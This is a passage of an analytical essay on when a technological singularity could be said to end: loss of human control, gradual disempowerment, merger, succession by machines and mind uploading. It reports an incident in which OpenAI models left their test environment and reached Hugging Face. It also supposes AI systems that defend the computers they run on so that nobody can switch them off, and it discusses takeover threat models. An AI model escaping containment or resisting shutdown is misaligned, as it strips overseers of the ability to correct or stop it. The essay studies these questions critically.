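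| Who decides | What people could do about it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| An AI invests a pension fund's money | The trustees could replace it tomorrow | A fee |
| AI systems run a power grid, and most of the engineers have retired | The government could go back to manual control | Months of power cuts |
| AI systems command every army | One country could go back to human officers | Probable defeat in the next war |
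| AI systems defend the computers they run on | Nothing | No price would be enough |

People clearly control the pension fund and clearly don't control the systems that defend themselves, but the power grid and the armies are harder to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if their institutions no longer let them challenge decisions and change the aims and rules, and they have no realistic way to regain that influence. People can keep this influence without supervising every action or understanding every component. By this demanding standard, the power grid would not be a case of permanent disempowerment. The armies would be one only if countries could never agree to change back together.

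Official definitions disagree about whether a loss of control has to be permanent. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared them and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat it as irreversible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI safety experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report 2026 allows for both, judging by a summary from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, which says the report warns that control could be expensive or even impossible to regain. A bill in the American Senate is the furthest from requiring permanence, because it counts any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

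The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models in July 2026 would count as a loss of control under the Senate bill, because nobody had meant the models to leave their test environment. It would not count under the Singapore definition, because OpenAI could still shut them down. The human era didn't end that week, so a criterion for the end of the singularity needs a stricter definition, like Singapore's.

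Stix and colleagues rank incidents by how much harm they do and by how hard they are to stop. Only the second scale matters for dating the end of a singularity. Humans would still be in control after an accident that killed thousands of people if engineers could prevent the next one, but not if nobody could ever switch off a system, even a harmless one. The ranking is less useful when control is lost slowly, because it leaves out human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to include.

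### Too late before anyone notices

People could lose the ability to change the outcome long before any machine was visibly in charge. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. He thought this point might come years before superhuman AI was in use or the world economy was doubling in four years.

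In one example, a laboratory has confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to talk them out of it. The machines may need years to conquer the world, but people can oppose them only with another machine they can't trust. In a second, many weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that no government will slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at very little except persuasion, and politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the danger seriously.

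In support, Kokotajlo quotes Ord, who thought people should focus on the time when they can still act and not on the time of the catastrophe itself. That is sensible advice for planning a career in AI safety, which was Kokotajlo's subject. But it gives a strange result when used to date the end of the singularity. In the persuasion example, people lose the ability to steer before any machine is more intelligent than they are, so by Vinge's definition the singularity would end before it began.

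The point of no return also depends on who is trying to change course. In 2020 the people working to reduce AI risk were a small group with little power. A president who could close every data centre in the country would have reached that point later than they did.

Whether humans can still steer may also depend on political will. *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, in which people could still turn the machines off in theory but governments no longer have the will to do it. One objection is that political will comes and goes, so its absence can't be a point of no return. It can grow fast. Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, said in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had gained importance as an issue since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,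 calls for global action* (2026).

But the cost of turning back can grow as well. Suppose that switching off the machines would cost a country 1% of its income now, and that this cost doubles every year as the country comes to rely on them. Frightened voters might accept a loss of 20%. After four years the cost would be 16%, so they could still act. After five it would be 32%, so if they became frightened only in the sixth year, the cost would already be too high.

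### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kokotajlo ends by noting that people may lose their influence over several years, and that this may already have begun. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this could happen without any machine seizing power, or even wanting to. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. An institution that can't function without people has to keep them alive, reasonably capable and willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders think of them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

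Businesses need people as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work, whether or not any of them cares about her. If AI does her job better and more cheaply, she has less to spend, and businesses have less reason to supply what she wants. A firm that insisted on human oversight would fall behind firms that didn't. People might also stop learning skills that machines were about to acquire, and so become replaceable sooner.

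People might have little warning that they are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. Early competition from AI may also look harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants' values shape what those teams produce, and the teams outcompete everyone else, people could lose influence even while they still held every job.

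Culture has also depended on people, because ideas spread from person to person. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear with them. That limited the damage, though not enough to prevent wars and genocides. If AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what people read, an idea can spread without benefiting anyone. A small example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

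Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but who have little influence within modern states. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, but researchers still dispute how large that effect is. If the paper is right, people could stop wanting to steer before they lost the ability to, and no struggle would mark the date when they lost it.

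States need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the police loyal and worry about mass protests. AI could generate the revenue, police the population and do the work of officials. It could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand without AI. Politicians might still sign every law, but ask AI systems what to sign and what existing laws mean.

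### A government that doesn't need its workers

Suppose a country's income is 100. Workers earn 60, the owners of capital earn 40, and the government taxes both at 30%. AI then raises the country's income tenfold, to 1,000, but total wages fall to 20. The government keeps the same tax rate and starts giving half its revenue to the public.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 1,000 |
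| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Government revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Revenue from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike | 6% | 0.2% |
| Revenue lost if all workers strike | at least 60% | 2% |
| Wages after tax, plus payments from the government | 42 | 164 |

People are nearly four times better off, even without counting income from capital. But a strike by a tenth of them would have 97% less effect on government revenue than before. Halving the payments would save the government 75, while the longest and most united strike in history would cost it 6.

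Voters could still reverse the cut at the next election, so they have not lost control by the test of stopping, reversing and redirecting. But ignoring them has become less risky for a government. Before AI, a government that cancelled an election risked losing its taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines also did the work of soldiers and officials, it would risk very little, and only the constitution would protect the voters.

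Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are relevant because their citizens are fairly prosperous but have little say in government, much like the people in the example. Norway also has a great deal of oil but is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in revenue if they are strong enough beforehand. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run the state.

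*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. An early tax would help keep people fed, but it would also make the government depend on AI for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic power then need the state to protect their interests, just as the state needs them less. Giving citizens shares in AI companies and taxing the dividends might preserve more of their influence, though they would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership.

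The same problem arises elsewhere. People might ask the state to protect culture from manipulation by AI, for example, but a state that decides what its citizens may read is harder for them to oppose.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to object that people would notice all this and stop it. They answer that companies which profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, so each loss makes the next one harder to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too mechanical because every feedback loop in the account makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise against it. In real societies, he argues, people who lose their livelihoods or status form movements, and their opponents form others. The path could branch or reverse, and the expectation of advanced AI might cause an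 upheaval before the AI arrived.

Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Vinge thought they had no real choice, because each advance in automation is so advantageous that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and compared the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start. On this view, people can influence how the singularity begins, but perhaps not what happens afterwards.

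Jedlička is right that a slide towards disempowerment isn't inevitable, but resistance works best early. In the government revenue example, a strike by a tenth of workers does thirty times as much damage before AI as after it. Wages may still be rising when workers have the most power. A movement that formed only after wages collapsed would have very little leverage, even though it would have plenty of members.

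### Whether this would be an end

The fastest change might begin when humans lose control. Vinge described the singularity as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", so on his account most of the change comes after people have lost their influence. Similarly, two of Mexico's worst epidemics came in 1545 and 1576, decades after the Aztec Empire fell in 1521, and the people who lived through them would not have thought the upheaval had ended with the empire.

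The best reply is that the empire had ended, and that the upheaval was something else. Whether this is convincing depends on why someone is asking. Someone deciding whether to join a protest movement needs to know when protest will stop working, while someone wondering when the world will be calm enough to raise children needs a different date. That date may be much later, because upheaval can continue after humans lose the ability to steer.

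People still have some control to lose, even though no person or government chose the present path of technology and no committee runs the world economy. The test applies to particular decisions, and people have sometimes reversed very large ones. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry stopped making most of them. People also have influence because they are needed, even when they don't coordinate it, and they can lose that influence too.

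This objection does show that the criterion has to specify which humans must be able to steer. Many people have never had any influence over their government. If one dictator commanded all the machines, a human would still be steering, so by this criterion the singularity would not have ended, although for everyone else the situation would differ little from one in which no human was steering.

### Dominance in some areas only

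In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, questioned its assumption that superior machines would take over. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which people think it important to be in charge. He thought it far from certain that superintelligent machines would do this, because very intelligent beings may have neither the desire nor the ability to run everyone else's lives. As an example, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president.

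The alternative is "Limited AI", which might dominate some niche that people don't occupy. Nielsen compares it to bacteria. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, and they mostly don't compete for the same things. People might even use such machines, as they use the *Penicillium* fungus to make an antibiotic. Large parts of human life would go on much as before, with people still in charge of them.

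The comparison with bacteria is only partly reassuring, because people kill bacteria that get in their way. Machines would also need energy, land and raw materials, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies could outbid people for them. Nielsen's argument is still a good one against Vinge, who moves quickly from superior intelligence to the end of the human era. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, in which machines need no ambition because people find it easier to hand them one task after another.

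If Nielsen is right, human control would end in some areas and not in others. People might have no influence over finance or scientific research but still decide how to bring up their children and what their towns should look like. By this criterion, the singularity would end at different times in different areas, and in some it might never end.

### Delegation and loss

People often hand over decisions without losing control of them. Airline passengers don't fly the plane, and most voters couldn't run a central bank. Sienicki and Sienicki say that control depends on whether people can still change the aims, the rules and who has the authority. A parliament that let AI write its budget for fifty years would not have lost control permanently if it could still take the job back.

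A legislature might let AI write its budgets for so long that no living official had ever written one. It might then not know whether it could take the work back, and members who voted to do so might need an AI to tell them how. A House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes active loss of control from passive loss, in which people stop exercising proper oversight. Until the legislature tried to take the work back, passive loss could look exactly like delegation.

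Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not how much they could take back. A country that delegated 95% of its decisions might be able to reclaim them all within a month, while one that delegated only control of its nuclear weapons might never get it back. A better test would be to occasionally take some decisions back and record how long it took and what went wrong. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, since people might learn to do better.

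### The line that governments drew in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always remain in control of AI. He had just received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who direct the institute, the British government's AI research body. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

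Burnham's "tipping point" comes before any loss of control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, but The Straits Times reported that he admitted the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November.

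People in the laboratories proposed limits of their own, mostly on speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, similar to the limit Altman wanted governments to set. Burnham told the committee that some people in the industry had also become worried and thought intervention was necessary. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether the companies keep to such limits. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript he published, the MP Liam Byrne (2026) told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

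In the same transcript, Burnham defines control as AI doing "what we want", with people able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. This covers stopping and redirecting a machine, but not what people would lose by doing so. It also doesn't specify who "we" are. In the example of the government that no longer needs its workers, every machine might do exactly what the government wanted. Humans would then still be in control by Burnham's definition, although voters would have lost most of their means of making the government do what they wanted.

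## It ends when humans merge with machines or are succeeded by them

Some writers expect people and machines to merge, after which it would no longer make sense to ask whether people control machines. The singularity could end then because people would no longer have a rival to keep up with. If machines or greatly altered people instead take over humanity's leading role, it could end once they have fully done so.

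Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes Ray Kurzweil's use of the word, in which humans become mostly technological, from a use in which superintelligent AI pushes humans into second place. Sam Altman treated these as alternatives in a 2017 blog post, which Torres (2026) quotes with alarm in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Altman wrote that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

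### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the history of the universe as the evolution of information and divides it into six epochs, each of which produces the next.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms | DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Technology evolves |
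| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | The merged intelligence, by now mostly nonbiological, spreads into space |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | – |

In the fifth epoch, brains and computers join to combine their strengths. Brains are excellent at recognising patterns, but their signals travel at only about 100 metres a second, and a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections. Computer signals travel at close to the speed of light, and one machine can pass a skill to another almost at once. In 2005 Kurzweil imagined billions of nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, working in the capillaries of the brain. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects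 them in the late 2030s and says they would connect the top layer of the brain wirelessly to digital neurons in the cloud. *We Are the Borg*, a sceptical review in The American Scholar, points out that brain implants currently require long, invasive surgery and that nobody has invented the nanobots.

In the sixth epoch, the merged intelligence rearranges the matter around it to compute as efficiently as physics allows, then spreads outwards from Earth.

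Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps this scheme and adds dates. Humans are still in the fourth epoch, he writes, and the fifth will begin when AI passes a valid Turing test, which he expects by 2029. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. Alan Turing never specified how to run it, so the start of the epoch depends on whose rules are used. Kurzweil uses the rules from a bet with Mitch Kapor, which he considers much stricter than other versions. He expects people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s and to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

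Kurzweil's 2005 book is unclear about when the Singularity would be over. In one passage, the Singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads through the universe in the sixth, so it would last billions of years unless something can travel faster than light, a possibility he calls highly speculative. A few pages later, the sixth epoch takes place "in the aftermath of the Singularity", which puts the end much earlier. His 2024 book supports the earlier end because it defines the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and expand their minds.

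It also gives the best reason to treat a merger as an ending, which is that people will improve their own thinking "quickly enough to adapt". Kurzweil calculates that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster could make a century's progress in an hour. Nobody with an ordinary brain could follow that progress, but one of those scientists could, and might find the pace unremarkable.

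### What would make a merger complete

One possible measure of the merger is the share of a person's thinking that happens outside the brain. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that this share would grow because the brain's capacity is fixed while the machine part at least doubles every year. At that rate, an implant that started with 1% of the brain's capacity would match the brain in less than seven years and provide 99.9% of the total after 17.

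In Kurzweil's 2024 book, the nonbiological part of the mind already has thousands of times the brain's capacity when the two are first connected. At a thousand times, it makes up 99.9% of the total, and the later rise to a million times only brings that to 99.9999%. By this measure, the merger would be practically complete in the 2030s, years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. That date also looks slightly early on his own figures. He writes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. Going from a thousand times to a million takes ten doublings, or about 13 years, so people who connected in the late 2030s would reach a million times around 2050 unless they spent more.

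A brain with 0.1% of the capacity might still set the aims and leave the cloud to work out how to achieve them, much as a driver chooses where a car goes while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. Or the brain's contribution might become as unimportant as the percentage suggests. Kurzweil expects thinking with the cloud to "feel the same" as thinking does now, but people couldn't tell from that feeling which part was making the decisions.

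A merger might instead be complete when enough people have taken part. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil mentioned people who say they would refuse, and replied that twenty years earlier people hadn't expected to carry phones either, and now everyone does. But people can put a phone down, and few of them worry that owning one might end their existence. If 1% of the world's 8.3 billion people refused to merge, that would be 83 million people, about the population of Germany. Their numbers could also grow if their children refused. The Amish, who reject many modern technologies, double in number about every twenty years.

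Other people might want to merge but be unable to. Torres expects the "tech oligarchs" to keep everyone else out. Price alone probably wouldn't exclude people for long, since at Kurzweil's rate something that cost a million dollars would cost about a thousand 13 years later. But Torres also asks who will own the computers, which is a harder problem, because someone who rented 99.9% of her mind from a company could lose that part by missing a payment.

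The last candidate is the point at which no boundary remains between person and machine. Kurzweil told Big Think that the two "will be all mixed up", and that a device outside his body "may as well be" inside it. If frequent use is enough to count as merging, the boundary has been blurred for years. A stricter test would be whether the person is still there after the machine is disconnected. On the first day, someone might do 99.9% of her thinking in the cloud and still be able to unplug without harm. After thirty years, with most of her memories stored there, unplugging might leave someone her friends would not recognise.

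People who merge with machines could also merge with each other. Torres expects uploaded minds, which would exist entirely as software, to share memories so freely that they become a single hive mind. But the computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a mind that copied in knowledge from outside might also copy in viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way". This danger would give merged minds a strong motive to keep some barriers between them.

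People who decline to merge complicate all three measures. If 1% of people merged and extended their minds a millionfold, machines would do 99.99% of humanity's thinking even though 99% of people had refused to merge. The boundary between human and machine might vanish within the 1%, but a new one would separate them from everyone else. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that superhuman minds would seem to biological humans like "devoted servants", whose duties took up only a trivial part of their powers. Even if he is right, the singularity would be over only for people who had merged, because the others would still be living among minds they couldn't keep up with.

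### The case for successors

Machines could also succeed humans without merging with them. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of this century. In a later book, which Kurzweil quotes, Moravec described the robots of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". They would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values", and so be "children of our minds".

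The idea that machines could be humanity's heirs is appealing because people already accept something like it. Dying parents with grown children don't usually feel that their family is ending, and adoptive parents can feel the same way about children who have none of their genes. If what matters is passing on skills and values, the heirs could be machines. But the comparison depends on the values actually being passed on. Robots that could do everything people could do, but cared about nothing people cared about, would replace people without being their heirs in this sense.

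Sutton, who works at the University of Alberta and helped invent reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave Patel a four-step argument. No government or organisation represents a united humanity that could decide how to run the world. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that either AI or people augmented by AI will take over, so his argument also covers some kinds of merger.

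The first and last steps are the weakest. Governments don't need to agree about everything to restrict one technology, as they showed when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. The cleverest people don't generally end up ruling countries, but the gap between people and chimpanzees is a better guide to superintelligence than the gap between one person and another, and chimpanzees have very little power. The argument makes a succession look likely, but not inevitable, if AI keeps improving and nobody coordinates to stop it.

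In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) also recommends welcoming the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars to planets to life, and is now entering an age of design. People, like plants and animals, are replicators, so parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and what they designed could design further minds. Sutton sees this as the success of a very old human project to understand ourselves.

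He expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop and to be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and suggested regarding some of them as citizens.

Today's AI doesn't fit Sutton's age of design well, because engineers train models without fully understanding how the results work. This makes the engineers more like the parents in his account than the designers. The universe has no preference between dust and stars, so the order of the stages can't show that later ones are better.

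Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but wasn't reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them just because they were relatives. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, and that those who think the present is bad, as he does, will be more open to change. Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. He wanted people to give AI good values, as they try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give, but agreed that any change should be voluntary.

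That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. If people can refuse and most do, succession may not happen, and if it happens anyway, it isn't voluntary. Sutton could reply that individuals would be free to stay as they are while power moved elsewhere, but they would not have agreed to that shift in power.

Others fear that the machines that succeed us would feel nothing. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, writes in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer", and that they must stay that way. If such machines inherited the galaxy, they might fill it with marvellous works that nobody enjoyed. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that evidence for sophisticated cognition and potentially consciousness in AI is growing quickly. If he is right, this worry would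 fade, but Patel's would remain.

A succession would be complete once the successors had taken over the leading role. This could happen with eight billion people still alive and well, just as a couple can hand over the family firm and retire.

### People as parts of a larger whole

People might also continue as components of a larger system. Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, called this kind of change a metasystem transition. Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* defines a metasystem as copies of a system, perhaps with variations, joined together under a new mechanism that controls both their behaviour and their production.

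The origin of multicellular life is the usual model because it clearly shows every part of the definition. Cells once lived alone, and the earliest multicellular organisms apparently had no nervous system to control their cells. Now a skin cell can't live by itself, and signals from the rest of the body determine when it divides. According to *Operationalizing major evolutionary transitions* (2019), the most recent transition of this kind produced colonies of ants and bees, which are arguably single individuals with the insects as their mobile cells.

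The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expects people to follow the same path fairly soon. As Sandberg describes Heylighen's argument, better communication spreads good solutions, some of which improve communication further, until coordination becomes worldwide and people form a global superorganism.

It's hard to say when such a transition would be finished. Principia Cybernetica already counts human society as a metasystem, which would put the transition thousands of years before any singularity. But its definition also requires control over the production of the parts, which suggests a stricter test. An army controls what its soldiers do, but it gets them from families it doesn't control. A superorganism that determined how many people were born, and of what kind, would be much closer to a body.

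People who would rather not join a superorganism can take some comfort from evolution, because bacteria and many algae still live as single cells, in enormous numbers, long after other cells formed bodies. Leaving might be harder than staying out, because bodies often destroy cells that start multiplying independently. Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) point out in *The Metasystem Transition* that the parts also tend to become more numerous after a transition. Animals contain far more cells than the first small clusters did. So a superorganism might contain more people than the world does now, although each might have as little independence as a skin cell.

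### Whether a person would survive gradual replacement

The most complete merger would leave no biological part. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses moving a mind to a computer one neuron at a time. A tiny machine attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and replaces it, and the process repeats until none of the original brain is left. Chalmers asks whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

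On consciousness, Chalmers assumes that each replacement behaves exactly like the neuron it replaced, so the patient acts normally throughout and keeps saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to end it, or replacing a fraction of one if the machine worked in stages, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because she would be so badly wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would most likely remain.

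People can be that wrong about their own experience, as in Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage in which patients are blind but insist that they can see. But these patients walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would make no mistakes, so the example only slightly weakens his argument. The argument's reliance on perfect imitation is a bigger problem, because the procedure would fail if some of what a neuron does can't be computed. Some theorists also hold that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, the patient's normal behaviour would not prove that the patient was still conscious.

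Even if a copy of a person is conscious, it might be a different person from the original. A patient's exact twin would have the same kinds of experience as she does, but killing the patient would still end her life, even if the twin survived. Chalmers imagines a computer copy of himself, DigiDave, made without harming the original, BioDave. Most people would say that BioDave is the real Dave and should keep his house and his friends. It is then hard to see why DigiDave would be the real Dave if the procedure had destroyed BioDave.

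Suppose doctors replace a tenth of a woman's brain each year for ten years. On a psychological view of identity, a person survives if her memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way, with each state of mind causing the next. The woman survives all ten years, because the replacements never interrupt this process. On a biological view, a person survives only as long as her brain or her living body does. The woman is still alive after one year, as people are after losing part of the brain to a stroke, but she is gone after ten if the doctors have replaced her body as well. Nobody could say exactly when she died, and the person who remained would believe she had survived. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Fortune that people who enhance themselves may end their lives "unbeknownst to them".

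One objection to the biological view is that it would also count the body's constant replacement of its own matter as death. Its defenders can answer that a living body makes those repairs itself, while the machines take over from it. Schneider's warning applies to the psychological view as well, because someone who extended her mind a millionfold might keep so little of her old character that she would be the same person in name only. In that case, the enhancement would have ended her life, even though the silicon itself did no harm.

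On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to her. Dave would survive as DigiDave if the procedure destroyed his brain, but not if it left BioDave alive. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view but isn't sure. He says he would hesitate to have his own brain destroyed and uploaded.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that people who hope to live forever as uploads rely on two incompatible ideas. Their wish to survive makes sense, according to the philosopher Derek Parfit, only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, perhaps involving a soul. But they think a computer could preserve them because identity is only a pattern. A technician could run such a pattern on two computers. The two uploads would be different from each other, so they couldn't both be the original, and neither would have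 the better claim. The original would therefore survive one upload but not two, though it would be absurd to dread the second computer. Parfit inferred that survival isn't what matters. It matters instead, though more modestly, that someone has your memories and carries out your plans.

Weir's dilemma is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to pay for an upload. It matters less for deciding whether humanity has survived, because humanity, like a nation, has no soul that could make its survival all-or-nothing. Weir suggests that there may be no definite answer to whether England was the same nation before and after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Even someone who believes that each person has an indivisible soul could think the same about whether humanity has survived.

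### When replacement would be extinction

In one scenario, everyone alive in 2100 chooses gradual replacement, and by 2200 there are no biological humans left and ten billion conscious minds live in computers. Some are the original patients, but most are the patients' descendants of some kind and have never had a body.

On the psychological view, humanity has survived by moving into computers. Nobody died in the process, and people who remember the 21st century are still alive. On the biological view, uploading was the worst disaster in history, because it killed billions of people without their noticing, ended the human species, and left only very good replicas running on computers. The two views agree about every event between 2100 and 2200. Interviewing the uploads wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both views predict that they will say they survived.

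Minds that never had a body aren't continuations of any particular person, so whether they count as human depends on how "human" is defined. Torres would classify even the original uploads as a new species of "digital posthumans". Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "future machines will be human", and he now defines humans by the way they expand how they think. That definition is too broad to be of much use, because it would include anything intelligent that people had created, even machines that later wiped them out.

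The verdicts differ more in some worlds than in others.

| How the last biological humans disappeared | Psychological view | Biological view |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone became a conscious upload by gradual replacement | The people survived | The people died |
| Everyone became an upload, but the uploads feel nothing | Nobody survived in any way worth having | The people died |
| A scan destroyed each brain and produced two conscious uploads | No one upload is the original, though on Parfit's view little of value is lost | The people died |
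| People stopped having children and left the world to machines they had built | The people died and left heirs | The people died and left heirs |

The last row is the purest form of the succession Moravec described. It is human extinction on both views, because no individual lives on in the machines. Moravec offers a reason to mind it less, as parents mind their own deaths less when their children are doing well. If machines killed everyone, the world might look much the same afterwards, but people would have died violently and against their will, with less reason to think of the machines as their heirs.

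If some humans remained biological, the species would not go extinct on any view. But if the biological view is correct, the people who had already uploaded would still be dead. If everyone had uploaded, people who accepted the psychological view could say that the singularity ended when the last person did so, but on the biological view no one would have survived to see it end.

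## No end can be named in advance, or perhaps even at the time

All the endings described so far rely on ideas people already have, such as growth, danger, control and survival. Vinge thought that minds greater than ours would make many of our ideas useless. If he was right, asking someone in 2026 when the singularity will end is like asking a medieval monk when the Industrial Revolution would end. The monk might have said it would end when the harvests went back to normal. He had no notion of an economy that grew every year, so he couldn't have named the right ending and might not have recognised it if he had lived to see it.

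### The wall across the future

Science-fiction writers ran into this problem early because their job is to work out what technology might do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their grandest ideas millions of years ahead, but by 1993 their most careful extrapolations led to a near future they couldn't imagine. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a post-human age, as galactic ones once had.

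Vinge's argument depends on what kind of superhuman mind appears. What he called weak superhumanity would be a human mind that ran faster and so did familiar things sooner. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of thinking. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. People might likewise have the wrong kind of mind to understand the world after the singularity, however long they thought about it.

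Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to judge as good or evil, since those notions assume isolated minds that don't change much. People's minds are separate, and speech and writing carry little information between them. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Several criteria for the end of a singularity also assume isolated minds that don't change much. If forty minds merge to solve a problem and split into two the next day, it is hard to say whether any of the forty has survived, lost control or been succeeded.

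Yudkowsky, then an ardent advocate of the singularity, went further in a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He wrote that people who imagine life afterwards carry over assumptions from evolution, everyday physics and conflict between separate agents, and that none of these assumptions would hold. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

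### An empty Earth

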